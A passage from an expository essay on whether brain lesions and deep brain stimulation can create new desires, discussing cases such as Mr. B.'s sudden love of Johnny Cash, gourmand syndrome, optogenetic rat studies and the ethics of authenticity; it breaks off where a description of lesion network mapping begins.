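Being hasty is also different from being drawn to risk. Herz and colleagues point out that people with Parkinson's disease tend to be cautious by habit, so someone with less time to think may fall back on the cautious option. The effect of weakening the pause before a decision depends on the impulses a patient already has, which helps to explain why stimulation that does this does not usually turn patients into gamblers.

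Mania looks more like a change of gain than a release from restraint. The filmed patient was quiet, with nothing obvious to restrain, until the clinicians changed the settings. He then began to pace, joke and grab people. If he had only lost restraint, he should have stayed quiet until something provoked him. Release could still explain his behavior if the nucleus restrains us all the time and calm is the normal result. But his ratings of his own mood also changed sharply, and it is hard to see how weaker restraint alone could make a person ecstatic. The greater willingness to take risks in Voon's experiments supports the same conclusion, since it also came from stimulating the lower contacts.

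Release probably still contributed. The man said he did not want to do some of what he was doing, which suggests that he still had objections but they no longer stopped him. Current that reaches the lower part of the nucleus usually also passes through the upper part, so it could strengthen an impulse and weaken the pause at the same time. However, the change came too quickly for him to have learned that grabbing people was rewarding, which is evidence against a taught want.

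Impulse-control disorders on dopamine drugs are the best candidates for a learned desire. Herz and colleagues think the drugs make people more sensitive to possible benefits than to drawbacks, which would strengthen existing desires rather than teach new ones. But *Hold your horses* showed that the drugs also interfere with learning from bad outcomes, and a gambler who learns less from his losses than from his wins will come to overvalue the game. In DOMINION, more than two thirds of the affected patients had only one of the four disorders. If the drugs strengthened every desire equally, more patients should have had several. Learning would instead attach the desire to whatever a person happened to be doing. But the drugs might push only a person's strongest desire past the point where it counts as a disorder.

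How the behavior ends could help decide between these accounts. If the drugs only amplify the urge, it should weaken in step with the dose. A learned desire should take longer to fade, and should fade faster in patients who keep gambling and losing than in those who stay away from the casino. The recovery of Bandini's two patients fits both accounts equally well. They took one or two months to stop gambling, which is long enough for unlearning, but their doctors were also lowering the drug doses during those weeks.

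## New objects of desire after lesions and stimulation

The coin collector who became elated when his doctors raised the stimulation voltage already loved coins, and a man who gambles compulsively while taking dopamine drugs may always have enjoyed betting. In such patients, the disturbance probably changed how strongly or how freely they pursued something they already wanted. A few other patients took up something they had apparently never cared about, such as one singer's records or fine restaurants. These cases are better evidence that a disturbance can change what a person wants.

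People rarely hide a harmless taste such as a fondness for country music, so a man who denies having had one before is probably telling the truth. He also had no need to restrain himself from listening to it, so a release from restraint would explain little. The tastes are also narrow, whereas a general loss of restraint or rise in appetite should change other behavior too. And if the taste has no precedent, there is no obvious earlier interest for a change of gain to strengthen, although the rats with the induced salt appetite show that this argument is not conclusive.

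However, harmless new tastes are easier to explain as coincidences, because healthy people often take up hobbies in middle age but seldom commit a first sexual offense at 64. A new hobby in someone with a brain disease is therefore most convincing as evidence of a link when it comes and goes with the disease or the treatment.

### Mr. B. and Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., a Dutch patient who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. He feared uncertainty, constantly sought reassurance and hoarded things. In December 2006, when he was about 59, surgeons implanted electrodes in the nucleus accumbens on both sides of his brain. Within six weeks his anxiety and obsessions had eased, and his doctors then added cognitive behavioral therapy. Within six months his score on the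 standard symptom scale had fallen from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt so calm and confident that he began to call himself "Mr. B. II."

Mr. B. had never cared much about music, and his taste had not changed for decades. He liked Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. From then on he listened almost exclusively to Cash and bought all of his CDs and DVDs. He preferred the performances of the 1970s and 1980s, when Cash's voice was fuller. He would walk back and forth through the room to the music, feeling like the hero of a film. He did not tire of the music over the following years.

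This was clearly a desire rather than a passing impulse, since he sought out the recordings, had favorites among them and kept listening for years. It is also hard to describe as a stronger form of an existing desire. If the current had simply made music more rewarding, he should have enjoyed the Rolling Stones more too, but he stopped playing them.

Mantione and colleagues did not think Cash had become the object of a new obsession, because Mr. B. enjoyed listening, felt no anxiety beforehand and was not distressed when he couldn't listen. They suggested that his new confidence drew him to the songs, which suited the man he now felt he was. He said that "it seems as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS." On this account, his desire would be partly belief-led, and the stimulation would have contributed only by making him well. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2014), in *Brain Stimulation Makes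 Man A Johnny Cash Fan?*, similarly asked whether any effective treatment for his disorder would have had the same result.

### Conflicting reports of what happened without the current

Mantione and colleagues reported that whenever Mr. B.'s stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he lost interest in Johnny Cash and immediately returned to his old favorites, apparently without noticing the change. They took this as a sign that the stimulation directly caused the new taste. Neuroskeptic objected that this was an anecdote, not a blinded trial of stopping the stimulation.

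Such a trial seems to have taken place, with the opposite result. Mantione's *The ‘Johnny Cash’ compulsion*, a conference abstract published in a Dutch psychiatric journal, evidently describes the same patient. During a double-blind phase of the study, the stimulation was off without his knowledge, and he still listened only to Johnny Cash. The 2014 paper does not mention this.

The abstract is undated, but the trial's schedule suggests when the test took place. *Deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens* describes a trial of 16 patients, probably the one Mr. B. took part in. Patients had eight months of open treatment, then two-week periods of real or sham stimulation in random order, then another twelve months of open treatment. If Mr. B. followed this schedule, the blinded test came about two months after he discovered Cash. The battery failures could have happened at any time over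 several years.

The two reports have different implications for what sustained his taste:

| What sustained the taste | Current off without his knowledge | Battery run down |
|---|---|---|
| A continuing effect of the current | He loses interest in Cash | He loses interest in Cash |
| Learning | He keeps listening to Cash | He keeps listening to Cash |
| His expectations | He keeps listening to Cash | He loses interest if he notices |
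| *What the reports describe* | *He kept listening to Cash* | *He returned to his old favorites* |

A continuing effect of the current cannot easily explain the blinded result. If the effect outlasted the current by more than two weeks, a flat battery should not have revived his old tastes at once. He could instead have learned to value the songs during two months of listening to Cash while feeling better than he had in decades, and two weeks without current need not have undone this learning. But a learned taste should also have survived the battery failures, especially after further years of listening.

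Expectation is the only explanation that fits both reports. Mr. B. associated Cash with the stimulator, and he could probably tell when a battery had failed because his anxiety would start to return. But if the treatment worked, his anxiety should also have returned during sham stimulation, so he might have guessed that the current was off then too.

One of the reports may also be wrong or incomplete. The blinded observation deserves more weight, because knowing that the stimulator was off could not have influenced what he played. But it is only one sentence about one man's listening habits over a short period. It is therefore uncertain that his taste came and went with the stimulator, which was the main reason to think that the current caused the taste directly. Without that evidence, we know only that a man with very settled tastes acquired a new one while his illness, mood and daily life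 were changing.

### Gourmand syndrome

Lesions have also preceded new and fairly specific tastes. The psychologist Marianne Regard and the neurologist Theodor Landis studied a political journalist, one of their first patients, who had a hemorrhage in the right front part of his brain. Before the hemorrhage, "he ate what his wife brought to the table," according to The Spokesman-Review's *New Eating Disorder*. While recovering, he wrote longingly about roast lamb, couscous and mint tea, Discover magazine reports. Four months later he quit his job and started writing food columns. Another patient, a businessman, used to prefer a tennis match to a fine dinner, but after a hemorrhage deep in the right side of his brain he could not stop talking or writing about food.

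Regard and Landis named the condition gourmand syndrome and published their findings in 1997. They assessed 723 patients with a known or suspected single brain lesion and found the syndrome in 36 (5 percent), according to *Gourmand Syndrome*, an American Academy of Neurology press release about the study. In 34 of the 36, the damage was in the right anterior part of the brain. Causes of the lesions included strokes, tumors and seizures.

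Nearly all the gourmands had lesions in one area. As long as many of the other patients had lesions elsewhere, a longing for good restaurants after a brush with death or weeks of hospital food would not explain this pattern, because people with damage anywhere in the brain go through the same things. Loss of restraint does not explain the syndrome well either. Some patients had trouble controlling their impulses at first, but this mostly cleared up over eight years of follow-up, while the passion for food remained.

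A change of gain, in which the lesion strengthens an ordinary pleasure, is harder to rule out because nearly everyone enjoys good food to some extent. The patients' interest was more specific than hunger, since they cared about quality, shopping and the rituals of dining, and Regard found that they did not become overweight. But a person who starts to care more about food may well become more particular about it.

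Gallo, Gámiz and colleagues (2014), in *Taste and olfactory status in a gourmand with a right amygdala lesion*, followed one such patient for longer. RG was a pathologist and marathon runner who had grown up without fine cooking and thought his mother's food was the best. At 42 he began to lose interest in running, bought every restaurant guide he could find, and drove abroad just to have dinner at famous restaurants. His wife confirmed that the change was sudden. Four years later he began to smell his mother's cooking when there was none, and a scan showed a meningioma pressing on his right temporal lobe.

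Surgeons removed the tumor, but the passion grew. RG became a restaurant critic while keeping his other job, and he gained 50 kilograms. More than twelve years after the operation, doctors used radiation to treat a small remaining growth beside the inner temporal lobe. RG planned extra days around the treatment to visit good restaurants. A month later, the food at such restaurants bored him. He also seemed emotionally blunted, and his wife said he was like a different person, but he noticed no change in his interest in art or music.

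This history does not fit any of the explanations neatly. By then RG had spent about sixteen years enjoying restaurants and building a reputation on them, so a learned value should have taken longer than a month to fade. A change of gain would explain the quick loss better, but it would need a cause that persisted after the first operation. The damage to the right amygdala cannot be the whole cause, because it was still visible a year after he lost interest. Gallo and colleagues suggest that the remaining growth contributed by pressing on the temporal lobe. But the growth shrank only from about 3.5 to 2.5 millimeters, and they acknowledge that another effect of the radiation, or something unrelated to it, could have changed him.

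They also tested whether RG got unusual pleasure from taste. His sensitivity to sweet, salty, sour and bitter was good, and he disliked salty solutions less than other people of his age did. He scored 4 out of 10 on recognizing disgust in faces, where people of his age average almost 9. But they found no general increase in pleasure from tastes or smells. They tested him 16 months after the radiation, when the passion had already gone, so this is not good evidence that the passion was "wanting" without extra liking.

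Some reported cravings are narrower. Smithsonian's *Gourmand Syndrome* mentions a man who woke from a coma after an accident and had frequent, intense cravings for basil pesto, which had never meant much to him. In *Gourmand-Like Syndrome With Sugar Preference Following Parieto-Occipital Metastasis*, Bansal, Verma and Gupta (2026) describe a patient with dementia who began to crave sugar and refuse certain other foods after a cancer spread to the back left of the brain. They think the tumor disturbed reward circuits on the right by pressing on them, but dementia can also change what people want to eat.

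Damage to the right side of the brain can also reduce interest in food. *Lesions involving the insula are associated with reduced appetite and weight loss* analyzed appetite ratings from 358 patients with brain lesions. Reduced appetite was most closely linked to damage in the back of the right insula, a region folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. The pattern of damage accounted for only 13 percent of the variation in appetite between patients.

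### A collector of household appliances

Frontal damage often makes people hoard, but usually without a plan. Some patients grasp whatever is in front of them, and others feel an irresistible need to seize and store nearby objects. *Forced collectionism after orbitofrontal damage* (2002) describes a man who collected only household electrical appliances after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex and the frontmost part of the brain on both sides. He could not suppress the urge, but unlike those patients, he searched selectively and with a goal.

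This case is interesting because the man looked for appliances in particular. A patient who merely reacts to his surroundings should pick up cups and newspapers as readily as toasters, but this man had to keep appliances in mind and look for them when none were in sight. Weak restraint would explain why he could not stop, but it would explain why he looked for appliances only if he had always liked them. Such a liking is hardly shameful, but it would be easy to overlook if he had owned only a few more gadgets than his neighbors. He might also have come across an appliance early in his illness and found it unusually satisfying, and so could have learned by chance to want appliances.

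### Wants that experimenters chose

In all of these patients, the object of the new desire could reflect an unnoticed earlier preference. Experimenters can avoid this problem with rats by choosing the object themselves. They use a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into neurons in the amygdala, then make those neurons fire by shining a laser through an optical fiber. Control rats receive a virus without the protein, so the laser does not activate their neurons.

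Robinson, Warlow and Berridge (2014), in *Optogenetic Excitation of Central Amygdala Amplifies and Narrows Incentive Motivation*, let rats choose between two equally good sugar rewards, one paired with stimulation of the central nucleus of the amygdala. The rats pursued the paired reward and ignored the other. Tom, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Optogenetic Activation of the Central Amygdala Generates Addiction-like Preference for Reward*, also found that rats choosing between two levers that delivered sugar almost exclusively preferred the one paired with stimulation. Stimulating the nucleus accumbens, where Mr. B. had his electrodes, can have a similar effect. *Corticotropin releasing factor (CRF) systems* reports that when researchers stimulated one type of neuron in either region, rats chose the paired dose of cocaine four times as often as an identical dose without stimulation.

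The two rewards can also be different. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) let rats choose between sugar and cocaine, pairing the laser with sugar for five rats and with cocaine for six others. By the fourth day, the rats chose the reward paired with the laser 87 percent of the time on average, whereas control rats chose the two about equally. When only one reward was available, the rats responded within about 3 seconds if it was the paired one, but took over a minute and a half if it was the other.

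Warlow and colleagues also ran the experiment with the electrified rod, in which the laser came on whenever a rat was within 2 centimeters of it. Control rats often kicked bedding over the rod, as rats do to defend themselves against a threat. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. Many chewed the rod. They flinched at each shock just as the control rats did, so the stimulation had probably not numbed them. In another chamber without the rod, they also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with it.

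The stimulation made only some objects attractive. When Warlow and colleagues paired it with a wooden block, or with a rod that looked the same as the shock rod but gave no shocks, the rats showed no special interest. Only 7 of 29 rats worked hard to receive the laser by itself, so the rats were probably not drawn to the shock rod just because the stimulation there felt good. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the object must already matter to the animal, as something good or bad. Even then the result may not be attraction, since rats became more fearful of a tone when the same stimulation accompanied the tone and a foot shock they could not escape.

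In *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption*, rats chose between two bottles containing sugar water, alcohol, or alcohol made bitter with quinine. Stimulation reliably increased drinking from the bottle paired with it when both held the same liquid. When the contents differed, it usually still did, but the rats' existing preferences limited the effect.

### Whether the rats had learned to want the rod

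Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the rod experiment and then switched the laser off for a day. Rats in which the laser stimulated all types of neuron in the central amygdala had averaged about 14 shocks a day. Without the laser they took 3, and when it was back on the next day they took 11. Another group, in which the laser activated only neurons with one type of dopamine receptor, showed almost the same pattern. Most of the attraction therefore depended on the current state of the brain, as we would expect from a change of gain.

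But the rats had learned something too. The laser was off while they were behind the barrier, yet they climbed over it to reach a rod they could not easily see. The first group also took slightly more shocks than the control rats on the day without the laser, which Nguyen and Berridge think may be a small lasting effect of learning. The speed of the drop does not settle the question either, because a rat that touches the rod without stimulation gets a painful shock each time and can learn to avoid it. The rats probably learned where the rod was and what went with it, but needed the stimulation to keep finding it attractive. The experiments with sugar and cocaine may involve the same mixture of learning and stimulation, so they are less clear examples of learned desire than they first appear.

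In these experiments, the researchers decided in advance which reward each rat would come to pursue. A hidden taste for cocaine cannot explain the results, because the rats in the other group would have been just as likely to have it. A patient's history cannot provide this evidence. Nobody can test, for example, whether Mr. B. would have developed a different desire if the radio had played another song. The rat results also cover whole groups of animals, including those that responded weakly.

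The rats are a poor model of Mr. B. in one important respect. Their laser came on only with a particular reward or near the rod, and this timing determined what they pursued. His stimulators ran all day, whatever he was listening to, so the current by itself could not have singled out Johnny Cash. Mahler and Berridge (2009), in *Which Cue to “Want?”*, came closer to his situation by stimulating the central amygdala with an opioid drug, which acts for as long as it is present. Each rat became more strongly attracted to the reward cue it already favored. If the nucleus accumbens works the same way, stimulation should have strengthened Mr. B.'s existing preference for the Rolling Stones.

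## Personality change and whether the new desire is the patient's own

When Mr. B. began to call himself "Mr. B. II," he implied that more had changed than his taste in music. Ethicists have long worried about such changes. In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon weighs the physical benefits of DBS against the possible harm to a patient's thought and personality. But whether stimulation changes a patient's personality is a separate question from whether a desire that comes with it is his own. A patient may struggle against an urge that feels foreign even though his personality has hardly changed, or endorse everything he now wants after it has changed a great deal.

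### What counts as a personality change

A person's personality is how they usually feel, think and act, over years and in many situations. A personality change is a lasting shift in this pattern, but families can easily mistake other changes for one. For *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, Chacón Gámez, Brugger and Biller-Andorno (2021) interviewed 19 Swiss patients and 17 relatives who cared for them. One relative spoke of a "personality change" in a man who began greeting people with hugs, bought an expensive watch, booked big holidays without asking his wife and wanted to write a book. This behavior lasted only a short time, so it was a mood episode.

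Relief from illness can also look like a new personality. Another relative said that a patient now enjoyed going to restaurants and eating, which he had not enjoyed before. This sounds like mild gourmand syndrome, but he may have wanted to eat out all along. Someone with Parkinson's disease may avoid restaurants because he finds it hard to eat in public, and go back once he can manage a fork.

Some patients said they felt like the person they had been before the disease. Whether such a patient has changed or changed back depends on whether he is compared with himself a month before surgery or ten years earlier. The choice of baseline matters because Parkinson's disease and its drugs also change people. A few participants described hypersexuality, compulsive shopping or sudden mood changes that began before they had electrodes implanted.

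One woman's account fits none of these descriptions. She did not feel she had become a different person, but she was "not the same" and was much more anxious. She compared the operation to a birth and said it had distanced her from people who had not been through it. Brain surgery itself can evidently change how people see themselves, apart from the effects of the electrical stimulation.

### What questionnaires have found

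Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, studied 40 patients in Oslo before surgery and after three months of stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. Only 31 answered enough of the main personality questionnaire both times. Two of its seven scores changed. Persistence, the tendency to keep going despite frustration, fatigue and irregular rewards, fell from 2.3 to 1.7 on average. The 95 percent confidence interval for this drop, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.2 to 1.1 points. Self-transcendence, the trait that rose in Urgesi's tumor patients, fell by 0.9 points (confidence interval 0.1 to 1.6).

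Seventeen close relatives also rated how much the patients thought before acting, and reported that they did so less after surgery. The average change was about 3 points, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 5.7, estimated from the spread of the changes.

These results are weaker than they look. The researchers compared 17 personality scores without correcting for the number of comparisons, so they could expect about one significant result by chance, and they found three. They also had no comparison group of patients on medicine alone. The patients' daily dose of dopamine drugs had fallen by almost half, which could also have affected their personality.

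In *Impulsivity in Parkinson’s disease patients treated with subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation*, Pham, Skogseid and colleagues (2021) reported results after a year. Among 47 patients, persistence had again fallen by 0.6 points, from 2.4 to 1.8, with an implied interval of 0.2 to 1.0. Self-transcendence had not changed significantly. Relatives still reported somewhat less premeditation, but the change was smaller, at 1.9 points, and its implied interval of −0.4 to 4.2 includes zero. This study was a follow-up to the first at the same hospital, so many patients probably took part in both. The agreement on persistence therefore suggests that the drop lasts, but does not independently confirm it.

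Pham and colleagues interpret lower persistence as a form of impulsivity, but people might also give up sooner because they care less about the result. Neither interpretation implies that the patients wanted anything new. Their average depression score rose slightly over the year but stayed well below the level that suggests illness. The drop in persistence was not significantly related to the cut in medication.

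In *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, Arten and Hamdan (2025) compared 23 Brazilian Parkinson's patients who had electrodes with 23 who took only medicine and 23 people without the disease. Both patient groups were less agreeable and less conscientious than the healthy people, which suggests that the disease or its drugs were responsible. The patient groups differed from each other only in extraversion, which averaged 23.0 with stimulation and 27.6 without, a difference of 4.6 points with an implied interval of about 1 to 8. Arten and Hamdan nevertheless concluded that stimulation had no significant effect on personality.

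Their data do not settle the question. The patients with electrodes had been ill for an average of 17 years, compared with about 9 for the others, and were more depressed. Either difference could have made them less outgoing. Nobody had tested them before surgery, so they may already have been less outgoing then.

Even a perfect study of this kind could miss a new desire. Arten and Hamdan mention a proposal that DBS affects people's habits, roles and ways of adapting to life more than their broad traits. For example, a questionnaire about extraversion would not detect that a man had started listening to Johnny Cash instead of the Rolling Stones.

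### Why patients and relatives may disagree

Pham and colleagues concluded from their three-month results that relatives notice changes that patients miss. But the patients' own ratings of premeditation moved 1.3 points in the same direction as the relatives' ratings. That change was not significant, and neither was the difference between patients and relatives. In a study by Lewis and colleagues, 6 of 27 patients and 10 of 23 caregivers perceived a personality change. This gap is larger, but with so few people it could also be due to chance.

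If the gap is real, reduced insight may explain part of it. The circuits that connect the frontal lobe with deeper nuclei seem to help people recognize their own deficits, and both Parkinson's disease and stimulation can disrupt these circuits. Most of Chen and colleagues' elated patients lacked this insight.

Sometimes the patient and partner both notice a change but judge it differently. One of the Swiss patients recalled making many quick decisions and inviting people home during his "ups," which his partner did not appreciate. A patient may enjoy being more sociable while his partner has to do the extra work of hosting.

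Relatives may also get used to the change. Pham and colleagues think this is the most likely reason relatives' ratings no longer differed significantly after a year. But the impulsiveness may have faded, or 17 relatives may have been too few to detect it. The patients may also have had a reason to present themselves well before surgery, since they wanted doctors to accept them for it. They scored high on a scale of social conformity, although their answers did not show the usual pattern of faking.

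### The dispute over exaggerated claims

Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued that ethicists were writing about DBS as a threat to the self as if researchers had already shown that personality changes after DBS were common and that stimulation caused them.

Even some researchers who take personality change seriously partly support this complaint. Chacón Gámez and colleagues observe that many articles that portray DBS as a threat to identity are not based on first-hand studies. In a Dutch article on the ethics of DBS in psychiatry, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) write that the debate began with reports of Parkinson's patients who felt alienated after surgery, and that ethicists then concentrated on patients whose behavior had changed strikingly. Such cases cannot show what usually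 happens to patients after DBS.

Some questionnaire studies do report personality changes, but they are a weak answer to Gilbert because their results differ on which traits change. Persistence dropped in the Oslo study, one team found more anxious avoidance of harm after a year, and another found no change in personality after two years.

Standard questionnaires can miss what matters to patients and their families. Those used by Lewis and colleagues did not adequately reflect the changes that people described. Chacón Gámez and colleagues therefore asked their participants whether they or their relatives had changed as people, and let them answer in their own words. Only a few described a change in personality. They mentioned irritability, selfishness and euphoria, but also a cheekier sense of humor and more ease with strangers, which they welcomed. Some of these changes disappeared within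 months, while others lasted.

The Swiss researchers deliberately interviewed people with very different experiences, so their results cannot show how common personality change is. The interviews also took place at least six months after treatment began, and patients who feel much better or worse may misremember what they were like before. Thomson and colleagues reduced this problem by interviewing patients before and after surgery, and they too noted changes in personality.

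Gilbert's criticism therefore holds for the questions of how often personality changes and whether stimulation causes the change. Interviews and questionnaires without a comparison group cannot answer those questions, and in the randomized EARLYSTIM trial compulsive behavior declined in the patients with electrodes. But the criticism does not show that patients who report a change are mistaken, and a single case is enough to raise the question of whether a new desire is the patient's own.

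### A choice between mania and immobility

In *Manipulation of mental competence*, Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004) describe a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted in his subthalamic nucleus three years earlier. The stimulation had made him manic, and a mood stabilizer did not help. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts. His doctors no longer considered him mentally competent to make decisions about his own treatment.

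When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood returned to normal and he regained his insight and judgment, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. Doctors can usually end this kind of mania and keep the benefits for movement, but they found no setting that did both for this man. He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind and a severe disability, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, where he would be manic but could move and look after himself acceptably well.

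His doctors considered him competent when he was not being stimulated, so they asked him to choose in that state. He chose stimulation and the psychiatric ward, and moved there under a legal commitment he had agreed to in advance.

The case is troubling because the patient's doctors could adjust the current and so change whether he had the right to decide. *Manipulation of mental competence* argues that the ethical thinking of the time did not account for treatments that can do this.

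### A request for more happiness

In a 2012 paper called "How Happy Is Too Happy?", Matthis Synofzik, a neurologist in Tübingen, described a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and generalized anxiety. The man had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, as Mr. B. did, and his stimulator needed a new battery. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an excerpt from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, recounts how Synofzik and the patient looked for the best setting. Synofzik tried settings between 1 and 5 volts, and the patient rated his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10.

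At 1 volt, his happiness rating was about 2 and his anxiety rating was 8. At 4 volts, his happiness was 10, he felt no anxiety, and he compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts, he found it "fantastic but a bit too much," and his anxiety rose to 7. They agreed on 3 volts, which brought both ratings close to normal.

The next day, before going home, the man asked for a higher voltage. He felt fine, but he wanted to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that constant rapture might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for their mood to rise and fall so that they can experience good events as good. The patient gave in and went home, but after a while he stopped coming to checkups.

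He asked for more current when he was calm, at a setting he had agreed to, so euphoria had not taken away his judgment at that moment. But he had felt the effect of 4 volts only the day before.

### Three tests of whether a desire is one's own

On the *endorsement* test, a desire is a person's own if he approves of it when he thinks it over. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed an influential version of this idea. It assumes that people can step back from a desire and judge whether they want to act on it, that this judgment represents them better than the desire alone, and that whatever produced the desire has left their judgment intact. The man Coutinho and colleagues filmed did not fully endorse what he was doing.

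On the *continuity* test, a desire is a person's own if it fits the values he held before. The test assumes that people have fairly stable values, that these values make them who they are, and that a desire that does not fit them must come from outside the person.

Leentjens and colleagues reject the last of these assumptions. They distinguish numerical identity, which means being literally the same individual, from narrative identity, which includes a person's values, social roles, habits and understanding of his own life. DBS can change only narrative identity, which a divorce or the death of a spouse can also change. Nearly everyone has to revise his narrative identity at some point. They think what matters is whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating, and that a patient may even benefit from losing an identity shaped by psychiatric illness.

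On the *origin* test, a desire is a person's own only if he acquired it in the right way. The test assumes that a desire is not his own if its cause bypassed his ability to weigh reasons, even if he is happy with it, and that an electric current is such a cause. But many ordinary desires also begin without any weighing of reasons, as when someone starts to crave coffee or falls in love. A more plausible version excludes only desires that the person would reject if he understood how he got them, though this makes the test depend on endorsement again.

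The origin test gives different results for the four explanations of a new behavior. A released desire may have an ordinary origin, even if the patient has resisted it all his life. A belief-led want passes in part, because only the belief behind it comes from the disease. A gain change or a taught want is closest to what the test is meant to exclude.

### Where the tests conflict

The 62-year-old man's decision to be stimulated should be judged separately from the desires he had while manic. He made the decision with a clear mind, and it concerned being able to move, which almost anyone would value. It passes the endorsement test and probably the other two, although the case includes no evidence of what he valued before he became ill. Three years of stimulation may also have led him to enjoy being manic, in which case it would have influenced his choice even though it was no longer affecting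 his judgment.

His decision does not make the manic desires his own. A patient who accepts chemotherapy does not endorse the nausea, and this man may have accepted the debts and grandiose plans only because the treatment let him walk. The desires would fail the origin test, and probably the continuity test too, unless he had always been reckless with money.

Leentjens and colleagues hold that a doctor should follow a competent patient's wishes even against the doctor's advice. This view supports what his doctors did but leaves open what they should do if he changes his mind while manic.

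The patient who wanted more voltage had surely wished to be happy before the electrodes were implanted, especially after years of severe anxiety, so that wish passes the continuity test. His wish for a higher voltage was new. He may simply have learned that a higher voltage made him happier and wanted it for that reason. Or a brief experience of euphoria may have taught him to want the stimulation itself, as a first dose of a drug can.

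The second possibility is a serious concern. Nautilus retells a 1986 case in which a woman with chronic pain could control an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days using the electrode, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed an irregular heartbeat and a sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. If the man from Tübingen would have ended up like her, his calm endorsement the next morning was not a reliable guide to what he would have wanted on reflection.

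Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered DBS for depression, expects patients with electrodes in the reward system to demand more and more current. Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist who stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, replies that too much current there has given his patients at most a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. His patients had a different illness and were stimulated at a different target, so his experience is limited reassurance for a man with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens.

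Synofzik and his colleagues objected that nobody had shown the treatment would benefit the patient, that it is expensive, and that doctors need not go beyond a therapeutic setting on request, since patients do not set their own pacemakers either. Synofzik's refusal did not depend on whether the desire was authentic, and the group saw nothing necessarily unethical in using brain stimulation to make a person happier. Frank answers that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on his own mood. This is a good reason to listen to the patient, but he can judge how he feels today much better than how he would feel after a year of stimulation at 4 volts.

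Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash divides the tests most sharply:

| Desire | Endorsement | Continuity | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 62-year-old man's choice of stimulation | Passes, with the current off | Probably passes | Passes, unless he had learned to enjoy mania |
| His spending while manic | No sign that he endorsed it with a clear mind | Probably fails | Fails |
| The Tübingen patient's wish for more voltage | Passes at 3 volts, though he may not have weighed the risks | Passes for happiness, fails for voltage | Uncertain |
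| Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash | Passes, with the current on | Fails | Uncertain |

Mr. B. endorsed his new taste, but it broke with decades of settled preferences, so by the continuity test it would not be his own. That conclusion is hard to accept, because healthy people also discover new music. Mantione and colleagues' explanation, that the songs suited his new confidence, in effect relies on a newer kind of continuity. The origin test gives no clear result, because it is doubtful that the current caused the taste. Even if it did, he lost nothing he cared about and could stop listening whenever he liked.

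Whether the patient endorses the desire should therefore count most. Under the continuity test, even an ordinary change of heart would not count as a person's own, and the origin test either excludes too many desires or depends on what the person would accept. But when a treatment can alter the patient's judgment as well as the desire, asking once is not enough. A clinician can explain how the desire may have arisen, ask the patient about it at more than one stimulation setting, and ask again some weeks later.

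Once the man on the psychiatric ward was manic again, he would no longer be competent to withdraw his decision. To find out whether he still stood by it, his doctors would have to lower the current from time to time, and each time he would again be unable to leave his bed.

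## Whether the place of the damage explains the desire

Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex is neither necessary nor sufficient for an adult to develop a sexual interest in children. The schoolteacher's tumor displaced his orbitofrontal cortex, but other patients began to behave in the same way after damage to the hypothalamus, the hippocampi or the globus pallidus, and most people with orbitofrontal damage never do.

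Joutsa, Corp and Fox (2022), in *Lesion network mapping for symptom localization*, review a method for explaining how lesions in different places can cause the same symptom. It links the symptom to a brain circuit that all the lesions disturb, instead of to a single region. But a shared circuit would not explain why most people with damage to it develop no new desires.

### Why published cases cannot give a rate

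Case reports can't show how likely damage to a brain region is to lead to new desires, because they cover only the people who developed them, not everyone with the same damage.

Suppose 10,000 people have damage in region A and 500 have damage in region B. Ten people with damage in A and five with damage in B acquire the same new desire. The risk is 0.1 percent for A and 1 percent for B, so damage to B is ten times as risky. But the 10,485 people who acquired no new desire don't appear in the journals, so someone who collects all the cases finds ten from A and five from B, and A looks twice as important. If doctors also expect such changes after damage to A, they might write up eight of the ten cases from A and only one of the five from B, which would make A look eight times as important.

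Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, had to work with cases of this kind. Their two literature searches returned 1,354 and 3,837 papers, many of them duplicates. From these and from reference lists, they found 61 patients with a usable published image who had become aggressive or irritable after a brain lesion. The original reports didn't describe the behavior of eleven of these patients, whom the team included because their crimes were violent. The collection can show where lesions lie in people who became aggressive, but not how often such lesions make people aggressive.

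Some researchers have measured rates by examining everyone with a disease or treatment, as Prange and colleagues did for mania after stimulation. Regard and Landis did the same for gourmand syndrome and found it in 36 of 723 patients, or 5 percent, but 34 of those 36 had damage in the right anterior part of the brain. The rate among patients with damage there is probably higher, but it depends on how many of the 723 had it. If 180 did, the rate would be about 19 percent.

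### How lesion network mapping works

*Lesion network mapping*, which Aaron Boes and colleagues introduced in 2015, usually has five steps:

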